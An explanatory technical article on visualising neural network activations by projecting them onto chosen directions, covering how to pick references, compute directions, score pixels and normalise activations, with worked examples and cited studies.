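# Colouring and Ranking Neural Network Activations by Projection onto Chosen Directions

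## Activations, directions and what a colour map shows

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in numbers and computes new ones, called its activations, using arithmetic that is set by training rather than written by hand. A researcher who wants to know what information a layer's activations contain about an image, such as where the walls of a maze are, has to find it among tens of thousands of unlabelled values.

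Colouring and ranking by projection is one way to inspect a neural network's activations. The user picks a few activations as references, such as those at two positions in an image, and takes the direction from one to another. A dot product then measures how far each of the other activations lies along that direction, and the result sets its colour or its place in a ranking. Choosing the references and judging how far to trust the resulting picture are harder than the arithmetic.

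### A layer as a cloud of points

Many image networks are convolutional: each layer slides a small window over the layer below and computes the same weighted sum at each position. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, writes the sum as y = w · x + b, where x is the contents of the window, w is a list of learned weights (a filter) and b is a constant. Each pixel in a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, so a window three pixels wide and three high contains 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers, and the filter has 27 weights. Sliding one filter over the whole image produces one grid of numbers, called a channel. A layer with 128 filters produces a stack of 128 channels, all the same size.

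*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examines a layer about halfway through a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. At that point, after eight convolutional layers, the 64 by 64 input image has shrunk to a 16 by 16 grid with 128 channels, so the layer produces 32,768 numbers for each maze image.

There is more than one way to cut up such a block. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes it as a cube, with the width and height of the image along two axes and the channels along the third, and slices it into single cells, positions or channels. Slicing by position matters most here. Pick one square of the 16 by 16 grid, read off the number at that square in all 128 channels, and the resulting list is the activation vector of that pixel. ("Pixel" in this sense means a position in the layer's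 grid. Each one covers a region of the input image at least 4 pixels by 4, and in practice a good deal more, because the windows of successive layers overlap.)

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes the next step, which is to treat each coordinate of the vector as a dimension. Each pixel is then a point whose 128 coordinates are its activations, and the layer is a cloud of 256 points in a 128-dimensional space, called the activation space. Distances and angles in this space follow the same formulas as in two dimensions, even though nobody can picture it. The cloud doesn't show where in the image each point came from. A colour map restores this information by colouring each pixel's square of the grid according to some property of its point.

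Other kinds of network fit the same description. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps one activation vector for each. In the largest model in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a patch is 16 pixels on a side and its vector has 4,096 coordinates, so an image 4,096 pixels square becomes 65,536 points in 4,096 dimensions. A language model keeps one vector at each layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Outside convolutional networks, people usually call the coordinates of these vectors neurons or units instead of channels.

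### Dot product, length, cosine and projection

The method needs four quantities. The dot product of two vectors a and b multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The length of a vector comes from its dot product with itself:

‖a‖ = √(a · a)

Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite):

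cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Finally, a direction is a vector u of length one, and the projection score of an activation vector x along u is simply

score(x) = x · u

In a layer with only two channels, each pixel can be plotted as a point, with the first channel on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The direction u = (0.6, 0.8) has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and lies along a line through the origin that rises four units for every three it goes across. Pixel A is at (5, 0), and a perpendicular from A to this line meets it 3 units from the origin. The dot product gives the same number: 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Four more pixels follow as examples.

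| Pixel | Activation vector | Length | Projection score along u | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| D | (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | (0, 3.75) | 3.75 | 3 | 0.8 |

B and C lie on the line itself, one twice as far out as the other. Cosine similarity cannot tell them apart, because it ignores length, while the projection score doubles. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the length of an activation vector means anything in the layer at hand. (Many layers end by setting all negative values to zero. In such a layer no two activation vectors can have a negative cosine.)

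Two pixels of the same colour can have very different activations. A and E both score 3 and would get the same colour, yet they are 6.25 units apart, further from each other than either is from the origin. The score measures only the component along the chosen direction, so it omits everything at right angles to it, which in the maze layer is 127 of the 128 dimensions. Projection can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so if two pixels' scores differ by 7, their activation vectors are at least 7 apart.

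### One picture per channel, or one picture for the whole vector

The usual way to display a convolutional layer is to draw each channel as a small grey image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that does this live for webcam video. It draws one layer, which has 256 channels of 13 by 13 pixels, as 256 grey images tiled in an arbitrary order. The display works well when a single channel responds to something recognisable. Channel 151 of that layer responded to the faces of people, a cat and lions, although the training labels included no class for faces. Other channels detected text, flowers and fruit.

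Each grey image is a projection map. Its direction has a 1 for the image's channel and a 0 for every other channel, so the score is the channel's value. The tiled display is 256 projection maps, one along each axis of the activation space. Anything that lies along a direction not aligned with an axis is spread across many of these maps.

Viewing each channel as a separate image also makes it very hard to tell which places in the image have similar activations. Two pixels are alike in the layer only if their values are close across all the channels together. To check one pair in the maze layer, a viewer has to compare the same two squares in 128 images and keep track of the differences, and 256 pixels make 32,640 pairs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that even a few hundred channels can overwhelm a user, and comparing positions adds to the difficulty.

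Trim and Grayston explain the problem by comparison with block printing, in which a printer carves one block for each ink and presses them all onto the same sheet. The maze image has a red, a green and a blue block. Anyone can see that the finished print has only four kinds of pixel: light brown, dark brown, the yellow of the cheese and the grey of the mouse. This is much harder to see from the separate blocks. For example, if a cheese pixel has the values (200, 200, 0) and a mouse pixel has (200, 200, 200), they look identical on the red and green blocks and differ only on the blue one. A patient viewer can still work out the four kinds from three blocks, but a layer with 128 channels is like a print with 128 blocks, and a display that shows one channel at a time doesn't show how they combine.

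A screen colour has only three components, so a colour map has to reduce the 128 numbers to three or fewer. Trim and Grayston began by sorting the pixels into clusters and giving each cluster a flat colour, hoping that deep layers, like the input image, would contain a few tight groups. On a later project page, *n dimensional interactive scatter plot ndisp*, Trim describes two methods that need no clusters. One is rgb-projection, in which three chosen directions set the red, green and blue of every pixel. Siméoni and colleagues colour patches in two ways. The first maps the three directions along which the patches spread out most (the first three principal components) to red, green and blue. The second colours every other patch by its cosine similarity to a chosen patch. All these methods use the whole vector at once, unlike the grey tiles.

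### From references to a checked map

Making a projection map takes five steps. First, the user picks references, such as one pixel on a wall and one on the floor. Subtracting one reference's activation vector from the other's and dividing by the length of the difference gives a direction. The dot product of each pixel's activation vector with that direction gives a score for each of the 256 pixels. A colour scale then turns the scores into a picture on the 16 by 16 grid, or, if the items are sentences or whole images, sorting the scores gives a ranking. Finally, the user checks the result by trying other images and other references, comparing with random directions, or changing the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. This last step is necessary. Trim wrote that the results of the maze colourings were "too subjective to strongly support any specific conclusion", and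 asked whether the clearer images came from a better technique or from wishful thinking.

The method assumes that directions in activation space carry meaning, so that moving along the right one changes a property the network represents, such as wall versus floor. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. The projections can still be computed where the assumption fails, and the map looks just as colourful.

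### How this differs from saliency maps

Saliency maps look similar to coloured pictures of activations, but they show how much each pixel of an input image influences the network's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks pixels by their influence on the score for one class, such as "dog". If that score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, S = w · I + b, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. A single backward pass computes all these derivatives. At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value among the three derivatives for red, green and blue. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the dog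 score most.

A saliency map starts from an output. A projection map needs only the activation vectors of one layer and a direction, with no output or derivative. It is therefore better for finding which places are alike, but it can't show what the network does with the similarity. For example, it might separate wall from floor perfectly even if later computations never use the difference. Conversely, a dog's ear and nose could be equally bright on a saliency map even though their activation vectors have almost nothing in common.

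The two methods are most similar when saliency is computed for hidden activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also uses a dot product to estimate how a hidden position affects the output. It multiplies the activation vector at that position by the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output rises with each activation. But the gradient generally differs between positions, so the scores do not measure distance along one shared direction.

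### How this differs from t-SNE and UMAP

The other familiar picture is the scatter plot in which similar items form clusters. Two popular algorithms, t-SNE and UMAP, make such plots by arranging points from a many-dimensional space on a flat page so that close neighbours tend to stay close. They are good at showing whether groups exist. Birchfield applies t-SNE to the 16-number vectors that a small network computes for photographs of cats and cars. With a trained network, a point's nearest neighbour on the page belongs to the same class 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for an untrained one.

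A drawback of t-SNE and UMAP is that the position of each point depends on all the others. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) demonstrates the effect with a classifier of handwritten digits that learned to recognise the digit 1 only in its 14th pass through the training data and the digit 7 only in its 21st. At the 14th pass the big change was in the 1s, but it was hard to spot in the t-SNE and UMAP plots because all the points moved dramatically. The plots kept changing from one pass to the next even after about the 30th, when the network had begun to settle down. A fixed linear projection of the same data clearly showed the network learning the two digits. t-SNE is also sensitive to its settings, as Hohman and colleagues point out, so the same activations can produce rather different clusters.

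A projection score depends only on the pixel's own activation vector and the direction. If we add a thousand pixels from other mazes, pixel A still scores 3, though its colour may change if the colour scale stretches to fit the new scores. A point halfway between two others also scores halfway between them. In the table, the point halfway between A and B is (4, 2), and it scores 4, halfway between 3 and 5. Li and colleagues used this property to study a clothing classifier that confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. t-SNE drew the three as separate clusters, which hid the confusion. A well-chosen linear projection drew a triangle with most of the points near its edges, which showed that most of the mistakes were between two kinds of shoe rather than among all three.

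That projection was well chosen because the researchers already knew which three classes to look at. Li and colleagues grant that t-SNE and UMAP may be better for finding out whether the points form groups at all when nobody knows what to look for, since they have more freedom in placing the points and generally make better use of two dimensions.

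## Choosing references and computing a direction

Any two different activation vectors give a direction, so the user mainly has to decide which activations to use as references and how to combine them. Common methods range from a single click to training on hundreds of labelled examples.

| Method | What the user supplies | Vector, before scaling to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Line through two pixels | two pixels, a and b | b − a |
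| Single reference | one pixel, r | r |
| Mean of a region | n marked pixels | m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n |
| Difference of means | two groups of examples | m₊ − m₋, the mean of one group minus the mean of the other |
| Classifier normal | two labelled groups and a training run | w, the weights of the trained classifier |

### A line through two pixels

Suppose a layer has three channels, and the user picks a background pixel a = (1, 0, 2) and a pixel on some object, b = (4, 4, 2). Then

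b − a = (3, 4, 0)

‖b − a‖ = √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5

u = (3, 4, 0) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The third channel contributes nothing because the two pixels have the same value there. Swapping a and b would reverse every sign in u, which would negate the map without losing any information.

Rgb-projection uses three such lines. The user picks a pair of pixels for red, and the program draws the line through them in activation space and projects all the other pixels onto it. A pixel's position along the line, relative to the other pixels, determines how red it is. A second pair does the same for green and a third for blue, so the user can colour the whole layer with six clicks. Trim, who devised the method, started from the idea that direction carries more meaning than position in activation space. The three lines need not be at right angles. If the pixels in the red pair differ in much the same way as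 those in the green pair, red and green rise and fall together and the map shows at most two properties.

Clicking two pixels takes little effort, but the direction then depends on the peculiarities of those two pixels. If we replace b with b′ = (3, 4, 6), another pixel of the same object, then b′ − a = (2, 4, 4), which has length 6, and the direction becomes (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Its cosine with u is 0.73, so the direction has turned by 43 degrees. The third channel, which had no weight before, now has as much weight as the second.

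### One reference, or the mean of a region

With a single reference r, the direction is r / ‖r‖. This suits finding pixels similar to the reference, as single-patch similarity maps do. But r also contains whatever all the pixels have in common. In the example, the cosine between a and b is 0.60, even though the user chose them to be opposites. Subtracting the average activation vector of all the pixels first (centring) removes the common part. The direction then runs from the average pixel to the reference, so it is again defined by two points.

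The mean of a marked region depends less on any one pixel, and costs only the time it takes to mark the region. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, looked for one direction per class in two image classifiers, one for animals and vehicles and the other for clothing. After centring the activations, they considered the mean of the class and also the direction along which the squared scores of its members add up to the most. They settled on the first principal component within the class. It sounds like an odd choice, since it reflects how the members differ from one another and ignores how the class differs from the others. But in the later layers of the vehicle classifier each class formed a long, thin cloud stretching out from a common origin, and the long axis of such a cloud points roughly towards its mean. (A principal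 component has no natural sign. Hoyt and Owen chose the sign that gives the class a higher average score than the data as a whole.)

A direction made from one class may not be specific to that class. The directions for cars and trucks were roughly parallel in the early layers and nearly perpendicular only by layer 18, so an early-layer map of "car" would also have been a map of "truck". The mean can also fail when a region contains two kinds of thing. In the clothing classifier, t-SNE plots showed the images of bags as two widely separated clusters up to layer 49. Hoyt and Owen looked at the images and found purses with a raised strap in one cluster, and clutches and satchels in the other. The mean of two well-separated clusters falls between them, where there may be no bags.

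### Two groups and the difference of their means

Averaging on both sides gives the difference of means, m₊ − m₋. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) calls the line through the two means the "difference-of-means line" and projects activations onto it, as rgb-projection does with the line through two pixels.

Averaging several pixels makes the direction depend less on any one of them. Suppose the user in the example had averaged four pixels of the object and got a mean of (4, 4, 2). Replacing one pixel at (4, 4, 2) with b′ would move the mean to (3.75, 4, 3) and turn the direction by 12 degrees instead of 43.

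Averaging helps more in a wide layer. Suppose that wall pixels and floor pixels in the 128-channel maze layer differ by a vector of length 10, and that each pixel also varies randomly around its group's mean by about 1 in every channel. Subtracting one pixel from another leaves noise of about √2 per channel, which over 128 channels adds up to a length of √(2 × 128) = 16. This noise is longer than the difference between the groups, so the resulting direction has a cosine of only about 0.53 with the right one. Averaging 16 pixels on each side divides the noise by √16 = 4 and raises the cosine to about 0.93, and averaging 100 raises it to about 0.99. These figures assume that the random variations are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a convolutional layer share much of the image beneath them, so averaging 16 adjacent pixels reduces the noise less than averaging 16 from different mazes.

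Averaging helps only if the references share what the user is looking for. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) describe a case where the references don't. They had language models reason step by step and recorded the activation vector at each token of the reasoning. They then copied each vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and sorted the vectors by whether this produced the right answer. For each question, they averaged each group and combined the two means into a direction. Rotating one activation vector in the immediate-answer run to point along that direction raised one model's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. The sorting already used the correct answers, so the size of this gain is less surprising than it looks. When they averaged the directions over all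 the questions of a task, accuracy went back to 46%, because the directions for different questions had too little in common.

In the same experiment, Mehrafarin and Konstas varied how much of the second mean to subtract from the first. Subtracting none leaves the first mean, and subtracting all of it gives the difference of means. Their two means were close together, so the first mean alone also pointed towards the second. It gave 80% accuracy, and subtracting half of the second mean gave the 85%.

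### References that differ in more than one way

More references reduce random error, but they do not remove confounds, which are unintended systematic differences between the groups.

If the third channel in the example stands for brightness, the background pixel a and the object pixel b are equally bright, so u ignores brightness. The pixel b′ is on a sunlit part of the object, so the direction from a to b′ runs partly from dark to bright. A sunlit piece of background at (1, 0, 8) is identical to a in the first two channels and has the same score as a along u. Along the new direction, it lies two-thirds of the way from a to b′, and on a map it would look more like the object than the background. The remedy is to choose references that are equally bright. Replacing a with a background pixel as bright as b′, such as (1, 0, 6), gives the difference (2, 4, 0), which is only 10 degrees from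 u.

A difference in position between the references is easy to overlook. At the border of an image, the window of a convolutional layer extends past the edge, where most networks fill in zeros, so border pixels tend to have unusual activations whatever they depict. A user who takes the wall reference from the edge of the maze and the floor reference from the middle may get a map that highlights the edge instead of the walls. With sentences, the unintended difference is usually in topic or wording. If all the happy sentences are about holidays and all the sad ones about illness, the direction from sad to happy also runs from illness to holidays.

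Sometimes no choice among the available examples can separate the two properties. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which each kind of bird always appears against the same kind of background. A direction computed from those pictures could track the bird, the background or both, and the user can't find out which by averaging or by training a classifier on them. The user needs pictures without that pairing, such as a water bird on land.

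For text, it helps to build the groups in pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* takes the positive and negative activations in each pair from the same prompt with different answers attached, so subtracting them cancels most of what is specific to the prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas took both of their groups from a single chain of reasoning for the same reason.

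The second group affects the direction as much as the first. To find a direction for positive sentiment, a user could compare positive reviews with either negative or neutral ones, and the two comparisons generally give different directions. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) similarly distinguishes "bipolar" from "unipolar" comparisons, and warns that the variation a fitted representation keeps may reflect topic or wording.

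The labels can also introduce a confound. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes mean differences for validity and plausibility, grouping arguments by the model's own answers instead of the true ones. This suits a study of what the model classifies as valid. But if a model tends to classify plausible arguments as valid, its "valid" group will contain more plausible arguments, and the difference of means will point partly towards plausibility. A user who wants a direction for validity itself should group by the true answers and balance plausibility between the groups.

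### Choosing a view by hand

All these methods require the user to know which references to compare. An alternative is to turn the cloud of points around until something shows up. The Grand Tour, a technique from 1985, does this by animation: it rotates the points smoothly and at random in the full activation space, and draws their shadow on the screen. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* adds handles that let the user steer. Each channel has one handle, a point h on the screen, and an activation vector x appears at

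x₁h₁ + x₂h₂ + … + xₙhₙ

Dragging a handle changes how much its channel contributes to the horizontal and the vertical position, so it changes two projection directions at once.

The handles work well on the output layer of a classifier with ten classes. Its ten outputs are the network's confidence in each class and add up to one. An image classified as a sandal with full confidence lands exactly on the sandal handle, and one with confidence split evenly between sandal and sneaker lands halfway between those two handles. The researchers used these handles to find the triangular view of the three kinds of shoe. The first two principal components would have been a poor substitute, because the points in this layer spread about equally far along many axes.

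The handles become impractical when a layer has many more than ten channels. Channels in a hidden layer seldom have names that would tell the user where to drag their handles. To keep the picture a true projection, the two screen axes must also stay at right angles and of length one, so the squared lengths of all the handles add up to 2. *dtour* (2026), a recent browser tool with one handle per dimension, therefore readjusts the rest of the view after every drag. A typical handle has length √(2/10) ≈ 0.45 with ten channels but only √(2/128) = 0.125 with 128, so the handles crowd near the centre of the screen. Pulling one out to its full length makes one screen axis show only that channel, as the grey tile does. Setting a direction that uses a little of each of 60 channels would take dozens of small drags, each of which would move the other handles. *dtour* describes finding an informative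 view by hand as "slow and cognitively demanding".

Waiting for the animation to reach the view does not help much either, because in 128 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√128 ≈ 0.09 with any given direction.

Trim found the handles completely unusable on a layer with 64 channels and replaced them with a handle at the centroid (mean) of data points the user selects. Li and Scheidegger (2021) had already used a similar method in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, where the user drags a group of data points across the screen. They credit the approach to the 2020 Grand Tour article and consider moving points more intuitive than adjusting variables one at a time, particularly when the variables have no meaning of their own.

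Dragging a centroid amounts to computing a direction. If the user drags it as far right as it will go, the horizontal axis of the screen lines up with the mean of the selected points, and each point's horizontal position is its projection score along that mean. This is equivalent to the region-mean method, so it has the same weaknesses. Li and Scheidegger's tool first reduces each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP, which keeps the animation fast. But because UMAP is not linear, a direction in the reduced space does not correspond to any single direction in the activation space.

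### The normal of a linear classifier

With enough labelled examples, the user can train a linear classifier to find the direction. The classifier computes w · x + c and assigns x to the positive group if the result is above zero. The boundary between the two groups is a flat surface (a plane if there are three channels), and w is perpendicular to it, which makes w a normal vector. When the labels mark a human concept such as "striped", researchers call w a concept activation vector.

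The difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups. A trained classifier also accounts for how the examples spread around those centres. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a classifier can therefore separate the groups better when the line through the means is not the best direction for separating them. Using a classifier requires labelling examples, training it and choosing a few settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights.

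The typical failure is a perfect training score that isn't evidence the classifier has found the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts in a layer with far more dimensions than there were examples, and all of them classified their training examples perfectly. A flat boundary in 128 dimensions can split up to 129 points into any two groups, barring coincidences in their positions, so a user who labels 60 wall pixels and 60 floor pixels from the maze layer would get perfect separation even after shuffling the labels.

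When the groups are perfectly separable, many boundaries separate the training examples equally well. Without a penalty on large weights, the weights keep growing throughout training, which is why *Probing the Probes* keeps only their direction. In the standard setting, this direction moves towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. That gap depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary, so a few mislabelled or unusual pixels can change the direction a lot, whereas a mean weights every example equally.

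### Writing a feature and reading it

Even with unlimited clean data, the difference of means and the classifier normal can point in different directions, because they answer different questions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set this out with a simple model of a layer. Each feature, such as "this text is about cats", has a value z for a given input and a fixed representation vector v. The activation vector is the sum

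x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Raising a feature's value z by one moves the activation vector x by v, which is called the feature's writing vector. Reading the value back takes a second vector, the probe vector q, chosen so that q · x is approximately z. For this to work, q must have a dot product of about 1 with v and about 0 with the writing vectors of all the other features. The vectors q and v need not point in the same direction.

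In a two-channel example, suppose "cat" has the writing vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the writing vector (0.8, 0.6). The reading vector for "cat" must have a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, which makes it (1, −1.33). The angle between the writing and reading vectors for "cat" is 53 degrees. A happy text with no cat in it has the activation vector (0.8, 0.6). It scores 0.8 along the writing vector for "cat", nearly as much as a text about a cat, but 0 along the reading vector.

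In this model, the difference of means is a sum of all the writing vectors, each multiplied by the difference in that feature's average value between the two groups. If texts with and without cats are equally happy on average, only the "cat" term remains, and the result is exactly the writing vector for "cat". If the cat texts are happier, the result also includes some of the "happy" vector, which is the confound again. A classifier trained on the same texts turns towards the reading vector, because it would otherwise misclassify cheerful texts without cats. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes the same distinction for image networks, between an "encoding direction" that carries the concept and a "decoding direction" that filters out unrelated variation.

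The angle between a feature's writing and reading vectors can be far larger than 53 degrees. Garg and colleagues prove in their Proposition 9 that a layer can hold many features, all readable to within a small error, even when these two vectors are almost at right angles for each feature, provided only a few features are active at once. Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors, one for each feature and two spare ones. Each writing vector is the feature's own vector plus a large multiple of one spare vector, and each reading vector is the feature's own vector plus the same multiple of the other spare. The added parts have almost no dot product with each other, so they hardly affect the readings, but they mostly determine the directions of the writing and reading vectors. With a multiple of about 10, the cosine between a feature's writing and reading vectors is about 0.01,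 while the cosine between the writing vectors of different features is about 0.99.

Proposition 11 gives the condition that rules this out. If no writing or reading vector is longer than γ, and no reading is off by more than ε, then

cos(v, q) ≥ (1 − ε) / γ²

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cosine is at least 0.9, so the two vectors are at most 26 degrees apart. The vectors in the construction have length 10, which lowers the bound to about 0.01. The two vectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular only if at least one of them is long.

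Proposition 9 shows that such an arrangement can exist, not that training produces it. Mehrafarin and Konstas found evidence of a milder gap when they also trained classifiers on their two groups. The classifiers' weights did not point along the difference between the means. They explain that a classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise, which is why they built their directions from means.

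The reading vector is the right direction for a colour map meant to show where a feature is present. With plenty of varied examples, the classifier normal estimates it better than the difference of means does. However, the reading vector is a poor guide to which channels carry the feature. In the example, cats have no effect on the second channel, but the reading vector has its largest weight there, purely to cancel "happy". The difference of means is the better choice for finding out how the activations change when a feature appears, or for changing them deliberately.

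Most maps start from a few clicks, which provide too few examples to train a reliable classifier, so the difference of means is the safer choice for reading too. With a few hundred labelled examples, it is easy to compute both directions and the cosine between them. If the cosine is close to 1, the choice hardly matters. If it is low, it is worth checking where the two maps disagree, because a pixel that scores high along the difference of means but low along the classifier normal may well contain another feature with a similar writing vector.

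## Scoring every pixel and turning scores into colours

Once the user has a direction, the next steps are to score every pixel and convert each score to a colour. Each step has several possible formulas, and different formulas can produce quite different pictures from the same direction.

### Position on the line

Take the references from the earlier example, the background pixel a = (1, 0, 2) and the object pixel b = (4, 4, 2). The easiest score to read is a pixel's position on the line from a to b:

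t = (p − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

The score is 0 at a, 1 at b and 0.5 halfway between them. Pixels past b score above 1, and pixels on the side of a away from b score below 0. For p₁ = (2, 1, 5), the difference p₁ − a is (1, 1, 3) and its dot product with (3, 4, 0) is 7, so the score is 7/25 = 0.28. Similarly, p₂ = (4, 5, 0) scores 1.16 and p₃ = (1, 0, 9) scores 0.

So p₃ gets exactly the same colour as a, although it lies 7 units away from a, farther than b, which is 5 away. The whole difference between a and p₃ is in the third channel, at right angles to the line. A pixel's distance from the line is

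r = √(‖p − a‖² − t²‖b − a‖²)

which is 7 for p₃, 3.0 for p₁ and 2.1 for p₂. A second map coloured by r helps to catch cases like p₃. In a layer with 128 channels nearly every pixel lies well off the line, so the thing to look for is an r much larger than that of the other pixels.

The table compares t with four other scores. Here u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the direction from a to b, and the centred scores use the mean of the five pixels, (2.4, 2, 3.6).

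| Pixel | Position t | Dot product with u | Dot product after centring | Cosine with u | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.6 | −2.44 | 0.27 | −0.84 |
| b | 1 | 5.6 | 2.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| p₁ | 0.28 | 2.0 | −1.04 | 0.37 | −0.59 |
| p₂ | 1.16 | 6.4 | 3.36 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| p₃ | 0 | 0.6 | −2.44 | 0.07 | −0.41 |

The position and the two dot products differ only in scale and zero point, since t = (p · u − a · u) / ‖b − a‖. All three give the same picture if the colour scale stretches to fit the scores. The dot product suits directions without endpoints, such as a classifier normal, and centring it gives the average pixel a score of 0.

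### What cosine adds and loses

Cosine similarity ranks the pixels differently. It separates a from p₃ (0.27 against 0.07), but only because the large third channel makes p₃ a long vector. The squared cosine is the fraction of a vector's squared length that lies along the direction, so a pixel's cosine can fall because something unrelated became more active, even if the amount along the direction stayed the same.

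Cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation vector, and how much this matters depends on the network. Many transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard length before the next computation, so the original length has little effect there. In a convolutional layer, the length often reflects how strongly the filters responded, and a cosine map hides this.

Without centring, p₂ has a higher cosine than b, and p₁ has a higher cosine than p₃, but centring reverses both orders. The dot products keep their order because centring subtracts the same 3.04 from all of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists which quantities each change of coordinates preserves. Rotating the space or rescaling it uniformly preserves angles and cosines between directions, but only rotation preserves lengths and distances. Shifting all the activations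 by a constant changes the cosines between them unless the user centres first. All three changes preserve position on the line, which is another reason to prefer it when there are two references.

### Large channels and long vectors

In a dot product, a few channels with very large values can outweigh all the others. Suppose one of the 128 channels in a layer is always about 100 and the others are about 1 or −1. Two pixels that have opposite signs in all the other 127 channels still have a cosine similarity of (10,000 − 127) / (10,000 + 127) = 0.97. A similarity map of this layer would be almost a single colour.

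Centring or subtracting one reference from the other removes the problem if the large channel is constant. Neither helps if the channel also varies a lot. If it varies by about 50 from pixel to pixel and the others by about 1, it accounts on average for about 95% of the squared length of the difference between two pixels. Two clicks then give a direction that is practically that channel's axis, and the map is little more than a coloured version of that channel's grey tile.

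Siméoni and colleagues ran into this while training the largest DINOv3 model. A few channels reached very large values, which were similar across patches and images and grew with depth. Removing these channels from the finished model hardly changed its performance, which suggests that they carried little information. The network's last normalisation step had learned to shrink them, so the researchers recommend applying that step before using the final layer's activations. For earlier layers, they found that standard rescaling or principal component analysis worked better.

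Some patches, mostly in the sky and other nearly empty areas, had unusually long activation vectors. In a map of raw dot products, such patches can be the brightest in the image even though nothing is there. Cosine similarity corrects for their length, but not for any difference in their direction. Siméoni and colleagues removed these long vectors during training by giving the network four extra vectors, called registers, which took over from the patches in passing information around the image.

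Language models have the same kind of oversized channels. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few of them completely dominated cosine similarity, and describes three remedies. One is standardising, which subtracts each channel's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A second method removes the mean and the top few principal components, about one for every hundred channels. This is riskier for a colour map, because the user may be looking for something that lies along one of those components. The third method compares two vectors by the rank order of their channels, so a huge value counts only as the highest rank.

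Standardising changes some rankings much more than others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the order of cosine similarities before and after standardising, for five language models and four sets of sentences. The rank correlation was at least 0.86 in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was LLaMA2 on one of the English sets, where it was 0.65, though it was at least 0.93 for LLaMA2 on the other three sets. It is therefore worth making the map both with and without standardising. A pattern that appears only without it may come from a handful of channels.

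### Whitening and the causal inner product

Standardising treats each channel separately. Whitening also removes the correlations between channels, using the covariance matrix C, which contains the variance of every channel and the covariance of every pair:

z = C^(−1/2) (x − μ)

After whitening, the cloud of points has the same spread in every direction. A dot product between two whitened vectors equals (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ), so the user only needs to insert C⁻¹ into an ordinary dot product. If the direction comes from a difference of means, the whitened scores match those of Fisher's linear discriminant, a linear classifier, up to scale. Whitening thus turns a writing vector towards the matching reading vector.

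*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for doing this in language models. At its output, a model takes the dot product of a vector λ for the text so far with a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities for the next word. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every text vector, these dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between word vectors change. Training depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary angles between word vectors mean anything.

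Park and colleagues choose a different dot product by adding a requirement. Two concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as English versus French and male versus female, should be at right angles. They call any product with this property a causal inner product. They also assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to the formula they use:

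⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with each word in the vocabulary counted once. As *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* explains, this is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then using the ordinary dot product.

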